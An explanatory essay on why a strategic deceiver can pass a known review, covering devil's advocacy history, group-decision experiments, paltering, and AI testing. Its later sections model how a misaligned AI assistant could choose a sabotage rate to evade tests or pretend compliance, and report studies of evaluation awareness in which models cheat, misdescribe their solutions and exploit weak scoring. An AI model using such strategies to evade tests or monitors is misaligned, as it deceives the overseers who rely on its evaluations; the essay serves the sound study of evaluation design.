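# Why a strategic deceiver can anticipate and pass a known red-team procedure

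## Review by devil's advocates and red teams, and how advisers come to know it

Devil's advocacy and red teaming are ways of attacking a recommendation before anyone acts on it. Governments, armies and companies use them for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences. The principal, such as a minister or a chief executive, makes the decision and relies on advice. The adviser, a person or an AI system, recommends a decision, and the reviewer attacks or checks that recommendation. In devil's advocacy, someone has to argue against the recommended view, whatever they privately think of it. A red team is a group whose task is to find what is wrong with a plan or judgement, often by thinking as an opponent would.

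Devil's advocacy and red teaming, in their modern form, developed as remedies for honest mistakes. But an adviser who means to mislead the principal can learn how the review works and prepare for it.

Devil's advocacy, the older practice, takes its name from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began to require a case against each candidate for sainthood. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) gives the example that the advocate might argue that all the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church dropped the traditional post in 1983. Modern organisations adopted the role but were less concerned with deceit. The US Army founded a school of red teaming, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, in 2005, and its *Red Team Handbook* opens with a planning meeting that ends in failure even though nobody lies. The planners share the same training and guess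 at what their leader wants, and a junior member may know of a problem but be afraid to contradict a senior one. To prevent such failures, the school offers structured tools for questioning assumptions and finding the information and alternatives that such a group misses.

### A devil's advocacy exercise

Suppose a minister must choose between suppliers A and B for a national payments system, and the adviser recommends B. A reviewer then follows the steps in *Devil's Advocacy*, a short guide to how intelligence analysts practise the technique.

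The reviewer first restates the judgement with its key assumptions and the evidence for it. For example, "B is the better choice" becomes "B is the better choice because it can move every bank onto the new system within eighteen months, its price will hold, and three foreign central banks have been satisfied with it." The reviewer then picks the assumption that looks easiest to challenge. This may be one the adviser didn't write down, such as that the banks can run the old and new systems side by side for a year.

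The reviewer then rechecks the evidence for doubtful validity, large gaps and possible deception, and notes whatever could support a contrary view. For example, the three foreign customers might all run much smaller systems. Finally, the reviewer builds the strongest case for a different conclusion and presents it in earnest. That case should concern a real rival. David Ellerman, an economist and philosopher, argues in *Devil's Advocacy Within Organisations* (2025) that a genuine evaluation compares a plan with the best other use of the same resources, whereas many evaluations compare it with doing nothing. The minister therefore needs to hear a serious case for A, since almost any supplier looks good compared with a failing payments system.

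The exercise can make the minister more confident in B. It can also leave B as the preferred option but require the adviser to do more work on the migration, or expose a flaw serious enough to change the recommendation. The guide recommends the technique when there is a strong consensus on a question, when a group has worked on it for a long time, or when an error would be intolerable. It also recommends the technique when a manager wants to reaffirm a group's confidence in its judgement, and an undeserved pass would be especially harmful in that case.

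### The attempt to institute it after October 1973

In their joint watch report of 4 October 1973, the US intelligence agencies judged a major Arab-Israeli war unlikely in the immediate future. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel two days later. Later that month William Colby, the new director of central intelligence, wrote to Henry Kissinger that the agencies needed some automatic challenge to their own consensus. Kissinger had already observed that the problem came less from missing facts than from how analysts had interpreted them.

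Colby's staff began experimenting at once, and in January 1974 one of them played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts from across the agencies. A fuller study followed in November, based on interviews with past and present managers, most of whom opposed a permanent institution. Some thought the role drives its holder towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is a role. One officer wondered what policymakers could do with a contrary assessment that the agencies had no basis for accepting. Many thought analysts should work out their differences among themselves while a paper was still taking shape. The study's drafters noted that the options managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have a real impact.

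Richard Shryock, who headed the division responsible for the study, thought the challenge should protect analysts from three occupational hazards: their preconceptions, the way colleagues reinforce a consensus, and absorption in the daily flow of reports. All three affect people who are trying to get the answer right.

In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, Colby's deputy for the intelligence community, offered a compromise. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate only when a paper was unusually important or clearly controversial, or when a mistaken estimate would do serious damage. No decision by Colby has come to light.

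The idea returned in stages. In 1976 rival "B Teams" reassessed Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The first two exercises were quiet and constructive, but the third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, produced a polemic that soon leaked, and many intelligence officers remember it as a classic case of politicised analysis. In 1977 a small Senior Review Panel began to criticise major estimates before they went out. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, George Tenet, then the director, ordered the creation of a "Red Cell" to think unconventionally about the questions of the day. It took two more intelligence failures, September 11 and the missing Iraqi weapons, before Congress wrote alternative analysis into law in 2004 and gave organised dissent the official standing Colby had wanted.

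### What the experiments found

Devil's advocacy does reasonably well compared with no organised challenge. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making* looked back on more than twenty years of research and reported that groups perform better with the technique than when they rely on expert advice without conflict. It reported the same for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also puts forward a counter-plan. *Uncovering hidden profiles* examined teams in which each member held a clue to the best option that no one else had, so the team could find that option only by pooling what its members knew. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that simply talked, but they also had more personal friction.

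The widest survey is Coulthart's dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* (2015), which covers twelve techniques that intelligence agencies teach. Using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, Coulthart found moderate to strong evidence for three of the techniques, including devil's advocacy, and concluded that conflict tends to improve the quality of analysis. Yet one in three of the 80 analysts Coulthart surveyed at one US agency reported never using such techniques.

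The results look worse when a devil's advocate is compared with a person who really disagrees. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, began testing this in 1998. Participants sat four to a table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on one of eight compensation bands, ranging from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000", and every participant initially favored less than $150,000. The experimenters had scripted all the messages participants received. In one condition, everybody agreed. In another, one member argued for high compensation out of conviction, and in a third, a member made the same arguments, word for word, because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

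Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and weighed both sides. The devil's advocate led participants to produce more thoughts defending their original position, so the exercise seems to have helped them persuade themselves.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether participants discounted the advocate because they could not tell what the advocate believed. Using a management problem, they compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of advocate, and the script was again identical throughout. The group did not know the first advocate's real opinion, knew that the second disagreed with the assigned position, and knew that the third agreed with it. Sincere dissent led participants to offer more solutions, and better ones. None of the advocates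 made a significant difference to the number or quality of solutions, even when the group knew that the advocate believed the assigned position.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and tested whether they looked mainly for information that supported the option they already preferred. Some groups agreed from the start and others contained a real minority, and some of each kind used devil's advocacy. Here too, real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent one-sided searching. Confidence accounted for an important part of the effect.

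These findings conflict less than they seem to. Groups make better decisions with an assigned critic than with none, but a sincere opponent does more to make people think again. It is hard to tell how far either result applies to a ministry or an intelligence agency. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) noted in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that the techniques had received little systematic evaluation there. A more basic limit, where deception is concerned, is that the people Nemeth and Schulz-Hardt studied held their opinions sincerely. Their experiments therefore bear on bias, and don't estimate how often a devil's advocate would catch an adviser who was working to get a bad recommendation through.

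### Honest error and deception

Return to the minister, and suppose that the ministry's reviewers always put the same five questions to a recommendation:

1. What does it assume?
2. What evidence contradicts it?
3. Which alternatives did the adviser consider?
4. What is the worst case?
5. Who benefits?

Suppose first that an adviser sincerely prefers B but has underestimated the cost of moving the banks across because of an optimistic spreadsheet. The mistake is there regardless of how many questions the reviewers ask, or whether they ask any. If their first question happens to be about the spreadsheet, they will probably find the mistake.

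Suppose an adviser secretly wants B for reasons the minister would reject. This adviser thinks about the five questions before writing anything. If the reviewers are sure to probe the migration costs, the adviser gets those right and puts the distortion somewhere else. Such an adviser is a strategic deceiver, someone with a hidden aim who chooses what to say according to how others will check it. Even the fifth question, the only one that touches on motive, may only draw out an answer the adviser has prepared.

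A little notation makes the difference exact. Let a fault sit in any of *n* places in the advice. Write *c*ᵢ for the chance that the review exposes a fault in place *i*, and *p*ᵢ for the chance that an honest error falls there. The review then catches honest errors at the rate

*p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*c*ₙ,

which is an average over all the places. A strategic deceiver who knows the *c*ᵢ, and whose aim any of the places would serve, simply picks the place where *c*ᵢ is smallest. The review catches that deceiver at the rate min *c*ᵢ.

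The detection rates for honest errors and deliberate faults can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a fault could be in any of twenty places, and the five questions always expose it in twelve of them and never in the other eight. An honest error that is equally likely to be in any place is found 60 per cent of the time. A deceiver who knows the questions puts the fault in one of the other eight places, where it is never found. If a sixth question covers four more places, the rate for honest errors rises to 80 per cent, but the rate for a deceiver who knows all six stays at zero. The deceiver's advantage depends on knowing the questions as much as on intending to deceive. A deceiver who didn't know the original five would have to guess where to put the fault, and it would be found 60 per cent of the time, the same as an honest error.

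The model overstates the deceiver's advantage in one respect. Many distortions would not change the choice from A to B, so the deceiver has to find one that would, and the review may cover every place where such a distortion could go. The model also overstates how well reviews catch honest errors. An adviser who expects a question about the worst case will take more care over it, and perhaps less over matters that nobody asks about. Honest errors may therefore also become more common in the areas the review doesn't cover, but only by accident, and some will still be where the reviewers look.

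The standard manuals are designed for honest advisers. *A Tradecraft Primer*, the CIA's 2009 guide to structured techniques, starts from common errors of perception and judgement, such as seeing what one expects to see and continuing to believe something after the evidence for it has collapsed. The manuals treat deception mostly as something outsiders do. UFMCS's handbook has a separate tool for assessing whether a foreign actor has the motive, opportunity and means to deceive. A reviewer who applied it to the payments file would look hard at what the suppliers had told the adviser. Examining the adviser in the same way would be a further step, and an awkward one among colleagues.

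### How a procedure becomes known

A procedure is known if the adviser can predict its questions, methods, reviewers or timing. The prediction need not be perfect. In the numerical example, the deceiver needed to find only one useful place that the review would miss, and did not need to know about the other nineteen.

Advisers can often learn the review method by reading it, because it is published. The CIA offers *A Tradecraft Primer* to the public on its website, and UFMCS's handbook describes nearly fifty tools, including devil's advocacy. A written method helps reviewers apply the same standard from one case to the next and lets honest advisers repair weak work before submitting it, but dishonest advisers can read it too.

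Training spreads the knowledge further, along with habits that aren't written in any manual. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) builds its foundation courses for analysts around a common set of basic techniques, according to DIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008). The Army's school had just over twenty staff, who taught the classes and wrote the curriculum and the handbook. An adviser who has taken the same course as the reviewer knows what a good challenge is supposed to look like, and can guess which kinds of objection would not occur to someone with that training.

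Stable staff make the guess easier. The Senior Review Panel of 1977 began with three members, so anyone who sent it several papers could learn what each member cared about. Ellerman describes a related problem, in which a devil's advocate becomes "domesticated" and keeps dissent within bounds that everyone tacitly accepts. Ellerman proposes rotating people through the role, which also protects them from a reputation for disloyalty. Rotation would leave a strategic deceiver knowing less about the reviewers, but it would do less to hide the questions if each newcomer inherited the same list of five.

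Even an adviser who has read nothing about the review procedure can learn it through repeated exposure. Someone who has watched ten procurement files go through the ministry knows the five questions by heart, and knows roughly how long an answer has to be before the reviewers move on. Advisers learn the most from rejections. A reviewer who turns down a file usually explains why, because fairness requires it and an honest adviser needs the explanation to improve. The explanation identifies the argument that failed and, by omission, the parts of the file that drew no objection. An adviser who has seen enough of these verdicts can start to tailor files to what reviewers accept.

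AI gives advisers another way to anticipate the review, one that requires no manual, colleagues or history. Suppose the adviser is a language model, and the ministry uses a second copy of the same model as the reviewer. The adviser can draft its recommendation, generate the objections that a model like itself would raise, and revise until few remain. These objections won't exactly match the reviewer's, because the two copies work from different instructions and their outputs vary between runs. But both copies got their strengths and blind spots from the same training, so the reviewer may well miss a flaw that the adviser cannot detect in its own draft. A human adviser can rehearse in the same way if the ministry's reviewer runs on a model that anyone can rent.

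## Why passing a known review says little about a deceiver

An adviser who has rehearsed for a review will probably pass it. What the minister can conclude from the pass depends on how often deceivers pass compared with honest advisers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, puts a number on it. Let *s* be the share of advisers who are deceivers, *f* the rate at which deceivers pass and *h* the rate at which honest advisers pass. The chance that an adviser who has passed is a deceiver is then

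*sf* / (*sf* + (1 − *s*)*h*).

In an invented case, 100 of 1,000 advisers are deceivers. Of the 900 honest advisers, 810 pass the review and 90 fail because of honest mistakes. If the deceivers have not prepared, perhaps 30 of them also pass. Then 30 of the 840 advisers who pass are deceivers, so a pass lowers the chance that the minister is dealing with a deceiver from 10 per cent to about 3.6 per cent.

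If the deceivers know the procedure and 95 of them pass, then 905 advisers pass in total, and 10.5 per cent of those are deceivers. The minister learns almost nothing from a pass about whether an adviser is a deceiver. The share of deceivers is slightly higher than before the review, because these deceivers fail less often than honest advisers do.

Failures become misleading too. When deceivers are unprepared, 70 of the 160 advisers who fail are deceivers, so a failure is a good reason for suspicion. That falls to 5 of 95 when deceivers prepare, and a minister who distrusts the advisers who fail will mostly be distrusting honest people. The ministry would not notice the problem in its own statistics, because the overall pass rate rises from 84 to 90.5 per cent, which looks like an improvement in the quality of advice.

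A second round of the same review doesn't help if deceivers have prepared for it. Two passes then raise the chance of deception slightly, to 11 per cent, whereas they would lower it to 1.2 per cent if deceivers were unprepared and their luck in one round had no bearing on the next. In practice the minister won't know how many deceivers have prepared. If half have, the chance after one pass is about 7.2 per cent, so the review still helps, but less than the minister would think if they assumed that nobody had prepared.

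All of this rests on the assumed figure of 95 per cent. Whether real deceivers come close to it depends on how much knowing the procedure helps them and how well they use that knowledge.

### How announced conditions guide a liar

*A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012) opens with an incident at a full bar in Tel Aviv. A customer asked the hostess how early one had to arrive to get in. She named a time and added that, once the bar was full, only people meeting a friend inside could enter. The customer then claimed to have a friend inside, and said afterwards that they could not have known which lie to tell without her explanation.

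In their model, a listener announces a set of conditions and promises to accept anyone whose answers meet them. The listener cannot check whether the answers are true. The speaker wants to be accepted whatever the truth is, but has only a limited ability to invent a false story, so starts from the true answers. If these meet the conditions, the speaker gives them. If they break a condition, the speaker changes the answer that breaks it and checks whether the new set meets all the conditions. If it doesn't, the speaker goes back to the true answers and tries the next broken condition. If no broken conditions are left to try, the speaker gives the true answers and fails.

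Glazer and Rubinstein illustrate this with a search committee that wants candidates with consistent preferences. The committee describes three plans, *a*, *b* and *c*, and asks each candidate which of every two they prefer. Someone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* should also prefer *a* to *c*. A candidate who prefers *c* to *a* instead is going round in a circle, and the committee doesn't want that person. It announces four rules:

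1. If you prefer *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, you must prefer *a* to *c*.
2. If you prefer *b* to *a* and *c* to *b*, you must prefer *c* to *a*.
3. If you prefer *a* to *b* and *a* to *c*, you must prefer *c* to *b*.
4. If you prefer *c* to *a* and *c* to *b*, you must prefer *a* to *b*.

Three candidates apply, all of them willing to lie.

| Candidate | True preferences | Rule broken | Answers after following the rule | Result |
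|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | *a*, then *c*, then *b* | None | No change | Passes with the truth |
| Bob | *a*, then *b*, then *c* | Rule 3 | *a*, then *c*, then *b* | Passes with a lie |
| Carol | *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, *c* over *a* | Rule 1 | *a*, then *b*, then *c* | Fails, because these answers break rule 3 |

Bob's preferences are perfectly consistent, so he is a candidate the committee wants. But under rules 3 and 4 the committee rejects anyone who puts *b* in the middle, so Bob gets the job only by lying about *b* and *c*. From rule 3, he can tell that the truth will fail and which answer to change.

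Rules 3 and 4 are needed to keep Carol from passing. With only rules 1 and 2, Bob could tell the truth, but Carol would use rule 1 to reach the ordering *a*, *b*, *c* and pass too. Under all four rules, the committee also rejects that ordering, which is Bob's true preference, so Carol still fails after correcting her violation of rule 1. The committee ends up with exactly the candidates it wanted, but some of them have to lie.

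The trap depends on Carol giving up at that point. If she applied rule 3 to her new answers, she would reach Alice's answers and pass. Two of Glazer and Rubinstein's propositions imply that no set of rules of this kind can admit every consistent candidate and keep out every circular one if candidates keep following the rules from one false answer to the next. A fully rational candidate needs no guidance, because there are eight possible sets of answers to the three questions and four of them pass. Glazer and Rubinstein state that such a candidate can always pass, whatever the truth.

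They also tested how well people can find answers that satisfy known rules. The participants, who had all taken a course in game theory, first answered whether they usually went to bed before midnight, whether they preferred cheesecake or chocolate cake, and whether their birthday fell on an odd or even day of the month. They then saw six restrictions, similar in form to the committee's rules, and had to imagine that they could enter a lottery only if their answers broke none of them. Nobody could check the answers. Of those whose true answers already met the restrictions, 80 per cent gave answers that passed. Among those whose true answers failed, the rate was 54 per cent when the restrictions pointed them towards a passing set and 36 per cent when the restrictions pointed them towards another failing set. Two of the eight possible sets passed, so guessing at random would have worked a quarter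 of the time.

Of the 97 people in the middle group who succeeded, 68 per cent gave the answers the restrictions pointed to, much as Bob did. People in Carol's position who succeeded took longer, a median of 317 seconds compared with 125 for those who could tell the truth.

If deceivers passed a review 36 per cent of the time and honest advisers 80 per cent, a pass would lower a 10 per cent chance of deception to about 4.8 per cent. Such a review would be useful, which suggests that an announced procedure can still work when some people lie. But the people in the experiment worked alone on an unfamiliar puzzle for a small prize. Glazer and Rubinstein have in mind speakers with little time and no expert advice, such as a patient who wants a particular treatment or a suspect under interrogation. An adviser who spends three weeks on a procurement file, has seen ten earlier files go through and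 can test drafts on a language model is much better placed to pass. More complicated conditions would slow that adviser down, but they would also cause some honest advisers to fail.

### A testing game

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the speaker answers once and the listener decides immediately. A ministry usually watches an adviser for a while and then relies on that adviser in cases nobody reviews. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, model this second situation for AI systems. In their example, a company has built a coding assistant and wants to know whether it will plant security holes in the code it writes. The company thinks there is an even chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it would prefer to plant them. The company runs 1,000 tests and, if it sees no sabotage, uses the assistant for 10,000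 real tasks.

The simplest calculation assumes that a misaligned assistant sabotages tasks at a fixed rate. If it plants a hole in 1 per cent of its tasks, in tests and real work alike, its probability of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. After a clean run, the odds that the assistant is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000. This reasoning suits a machine that fails at random, and it is roughly right for honest error.

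The calculation fails if the assistant can choose when to misbehave. If it can tell tests from real work, it writes clean code in all 1,000 tests and misbehaves only in real work. A misaligned assistant then passes as surely as an aligned one, so the chance of misalignment stays at 50 per cent however many tests the company runs. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars carried software that recognised an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode while it lasted. The plan came from engineers rather than the cars, but the test still lost its value to the regulator because the cars behaved differently under test.

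Suppose instead that the company makes its tests so realistic that the assistant cannot tell them apart from real work. The assistant then has to pick one rate of sabotage, *p*, for both. A higher rate means more holes if the company puts it to use, and a greater chance that the company never does. If the assistant gains nothing from working honestly, it does best by maximising

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × *p* × 10,000,

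which is its chance of getting through the tests times the number of holes it then expects to plant. The best choice is *p* = 1/1,001, or about one task in a thousand. The assistant then escapes detection about 37 per cent of the time and, when it does, plants about ten holes in the 10,000 tasks.

By Bayes' rule, a pass now lowers the chance of misalignment from 50 to about 27 per cent. This is useful evidence, but far weaker than a drop to 1 in 20,000. More tests would not lower the chance further, because with 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, the assistant would cut its rate of sabotage to about one in 10,000 and still escape 37 per cent of the time. Adding realistic tests would still restrain the assistant, which would plant about one hole instead of ten if it escaped detection.

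The 37 per cent figure assumes that the assistant gains nothing from honest work. If each honest task in real use were worth more than about a thousandth of a successful act of sabotage, the same calculation would give a best rate of sabotage of zero. The assistant would pass every test and then behave well for as long as it could not tell tests from real use, so the company would come to no harm even though the assistant's aims were as bad as before.

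Most real cases fall between perfect recognition and none. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that occasionally sees a sign that could only occur in a test, or only in real use. If real use usually contains such a sign, the assistant can infer from the absence of any sign that it is probably in a test. It behaves well until it sees an unmistakable sign of real use, so it passes every test, and running more tests doesn't help. If tests usually contain a sign and real use rarely does, an ordinary-looking task is the assistant's best opportunity to misbehave. It misbehaves there, and a test that happens to contain no sign can catch it.

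The first of these has a counterpart in the ministry. If urgent files skip the review, and everyone knows which files are urgent, an adviser with a hidden aim can act scrupulously for years while waiting for an urgent one. The minister can then infer very little from a long record of passes about how the adviser will handle that file.

So far, the company has been assumed to recognise any sabotage that happens in a test. Kovařík and colleagues drop that assumption by giving the assistant a third option besides complying and defecting, which they call "pretend". Pretending means doing whatever best serves the assistant's aims without any risk of detection. The evaluator cannot distinguish it from compliance, and it is worth more to the assistant than compliance but less than open sabotage. A misaligned assistant therefore always pretends or defects, and the company records a pass whenever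 it pretends.

As in the example of the twenty places, the deceiver puts the fault in a place the five questions don't cover. Making the tests more realistic doesn't prevent this, because the assistant doesn't need to know whether it is being tested. In the payments case, an adviser could settle every doubtful estimate in B's favour, whether or not the file is reviewed, while staying within the range that reviewers accept as reasonable.

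Kovařík and colleagues call their models basic illustrations and warn against applying the results directly to reality. A big enough test set no longer guarantees that a misaligned system is harmless once the system can pretend or can sometimes be sure that nobody is testing it. Someone who looked only at the version with indistinguishable tests might miss this limit.

### What AI models do when they notice a test

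Much of this depends on whether an AI system can tell a test from real use. Researchers call that ability evaluation awareness, a term that often also covers working out what the test measures. Several groups measured it in 2026.

A model can notice a test without deceiving the people who run it. It can do exactly what it would have done anyway, just as an honest adviser can know that reviewers will read the file and still give the same advice.

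In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the AI company Anthropic tried to measure more than whether the model noticed it was being tested. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings tied awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), who examined the audit in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The 43 per cent can't be treated as a rate of deception, because the awareness might have made the model more careful, more cautious about refusing, or simply more inclined to mention the test.

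Measuring the effect of awareness requires comparing behaviour with and without it. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) did this for six models at OpenAI. They studied long tasks in which an AI agent meets a warning, restriction or other obstacle and must decide whether to respect it, and compared the agents' choices in a safety evaluation with their choices in similar situations in real use. All six models succeeded less often in the evaluation, which is the opposite of the usual fear that models behave well under test and worse afterwards.

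The Argentine news site Infobae reported the study's figures. The gap between real use and the test ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, depending on the model, against 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use. The overall success rate was 46.1 per cent, but success depended heavily on what the model guessed the test was about. The rate was 61.3 per cent when it correctly guessed that the test concerned respecting warnings, and 22.8 per cent when it guessed that the test concerned resisting malicious instructions planted in its material.

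The wrong guess explains the failure. A model that is trying to pass may well decide to ignore a genuine warning if it mistakes the warning for a planted instruction and so misjudges what is being tested.

This correlation could have other causes, since a model that reads a situation well might both guess the objective and act sensibly. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also varied what they told the agent. Telling it that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success. Telling it the correct objective raised its success substantially, and telling it an incorrect one lowered it. For these models, then, knowing the objective mattered much more than knowing they were being evaluated. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and the study covered only six models, so the size of the gap may not hold elsewhere.

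*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model. The paper sorted remarks about testing in the model's reasoning into those about the user testing the model's ability to follow instructions and those about the user testing its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. Researchers who record only whether a model noticed a test will miss this difference.

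There is also some evidence for the fear that models behave better when they think they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut as a trap. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when a line added at the top described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent.

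peralice's other findings make the low figure less reassuring. Across a wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. Yet in some runs it misdescribed its own solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. It also exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lied, overclaimed and took advantage of weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 did, and had improved mainly at avoiding recognisable traps. This is close to what Kovařík and colleagues' model predicts for a system that can tell tests from real work, though peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The findings also don't settle why Fable 5.2 behaves this way. Training that punished cheating in obvious traps could produce the same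 pattern without Fable 5.2 having any further aim.

It is unclear why one added line changed behaviour here when Hsu and Arnesen found no significant effect from announcing an evaluation. Differences in the models and tasks may fully explain it. But peralice's line also mentioned agent behaviour, so it hinted at the objective as well as announcing a test.

Together, the two sets of findings pose a problem for a principal who relies on test results. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that evaluation awareness can lead it to overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use. Lowering every score slightly would not correct for this, because some scores might need to be raised, and the size of the correction depends on what the model thought the test was.

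Counting a model's remarks about testing doesn't reliably show whether it suspects a test, because it may act on a suspicion that it never writes down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (ICML 2026) surveyed open-weight models in scenarios designed to tempt them into misconduct and found that most hardly ever mentioned a test. It argues that monitoring only the output misses unspoken awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Developers typically have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

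The most direct response is to make tests harder to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers do this by simulating real use instead of writing artificial scenarios. Models identified these simulations as evaluations about as rarely as they did actual use, so a deceiver would be closer to having to choose one policy for both. However, OpenAI warns that even simulations built from real conversations can be recognisable if a simulated tool returns something inconsistent, and that a setting which convinces one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Realistic tests also don't help with misconduct that the tester cannot recognise.

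### When a pass still means something

The argument so far assumes a deceiver who can work out how to pass and finds it worth the trouble, but many can't work it out. Nearly two-thirds of the people in Carol's position failed Glazer and Rubinstein's puzzle, although they could read every restriction. The models in Hsu and Arnesen's study often misjudged what the test was for, and a deceiver who makes that mistake will improve the wrong part of the file. Skill varies between advisers and changes over time, so a review that was informative about last year's AI system may not be informative about its successor.

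Imitating an honest adviser may be too expensive even for a skilled deceiver. Suppose the ministry accepts an estimate of migration costs only after ten banks have moved to the new system in a trial. An honest adviser who is right about B can arrange this at some expense. A deceiver who knows that B will struggle has to make a failing trial succeed, or pay for the repairs that would make B the good choice. In the example of the 1,000 advisers, if the expense left only a third of the deceivers able to prepare, about 52 of the 100 would pass, and the chance of deception after a pass would fall from 10 to about 6 per cent. The trial lowers this chance because it costs deceivers more than honest advisers. A requirement that is equally expensive for everyone, such as a longer report, drives away honest advisers as well. A reviewer who knows how much each kind of faking costs can design the test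 accordingly.

Kovařík and colleagues note that tests can establish the least an AI system is capable of, even when the system recognises every test. A system can do badly on purpose, but it cannot write working code that is beyond its ability. If the minister worries that the adviser doesn't understand payment systems, a hard examination that the adviser sits unaided will answer that worry. But the minister would be wrong to take the same result as evidence of good intentions.

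A review can also succeed by covering everything that matters. Suppose the ministry's questions would expose any distortion that could change the choice from A to B. A deceiver could then pass only by submitting a file without such distortions, and the minister would choose the right supplier. The chance that the adviser is a deceiver would still be about 10.5 per cent, but this decision would not suffer. The risk would return once the minister asked the same adviser about something the questions did not cover.

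## Advice written to survive a specific critique

Tailoring means shaping advice to survive the particular critique it will face, and it doesn't require any false statements. Suppose the adviser in the payments case knows that supplier B will probably take thirty months to move every bank, not eighteen, but still wants the minister to choose B. The adviser can truthfully answer four of the ministry's five questions, all but the one about who benefits, and still leave the minister believing that B will be ready on time.

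### True facts that mislead

The adviser reports in the file that three foreign central banks finished moving to B on schedule and are satisfied with it. This is true, but the adviser leaves out that all three run systems about a tenth the size of the minister's. A reviewer who calls the banks will hear the same praise, so checking the facts makes the file look stronger.

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. In one of its examples, a used car has twice failed to start in the past year. When a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems, the seller replies that it started last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit.

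Rogers and colleagues put 550 people in the position of that seller. One group chose between admitting the problems and lying, and the other between admitting them and paltering. Telling the truth gave a 30 per cent chance of making the sale and earning a $1 bonus, paltering gave 60 per cent, and lying gave 80 per cent. Although paltering was less likely than lying to earn the bonus, 71 per cent of those who could palter did so, while 55 per cent of those who could lie did. Participants also rated paltering as more ethical than lying. A review that catches only false statements therefore misses the kind of deception that people find easier to justify.

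A second experiment tested whether paltering works on someone who asks the right question. Eighty students each tried to sell a piece of land to a buyer who was secretly working with the experimenters. The land was worth $36–44 million for housing and more than $60 million for commercial development, which the buyer planned. The instructions prompted every seller to ask about commercial development, and the buyers gave one of three coached answers. Some told the truth, some claimed to be planning housing, and the palterers said truthfully that they had only ever developed residential property.

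| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The small differences between paltering and lying were not statistically significant. Sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the truth. Their trust in the palterers and the liars then fell by about two points on a seven-point scale. These sellers could not check anything, whereas a ministry's reviewers have a file and some time. But the buyers knew which question was coming, and that is the advantage that matters here.

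*Artful Paltering* also includes a survey of 184 executives, of whom 52 per cent said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations and 21 per cent said they lied outright. There is more reason for caution about the survey than about the experiments. Harvard later found that co-author Francesca Gino had committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about the paper's data, three of the other four authors state that Gino helped collect data only for this survey, and the fourth did not know.

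AI advisers can also mislead while keeping mostly to the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When instructed to argue for the theory, the model raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When also instructed to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.55 points. About 6 per cent of its checkable claims were still false, so false claims may account for part of this smaller effect.

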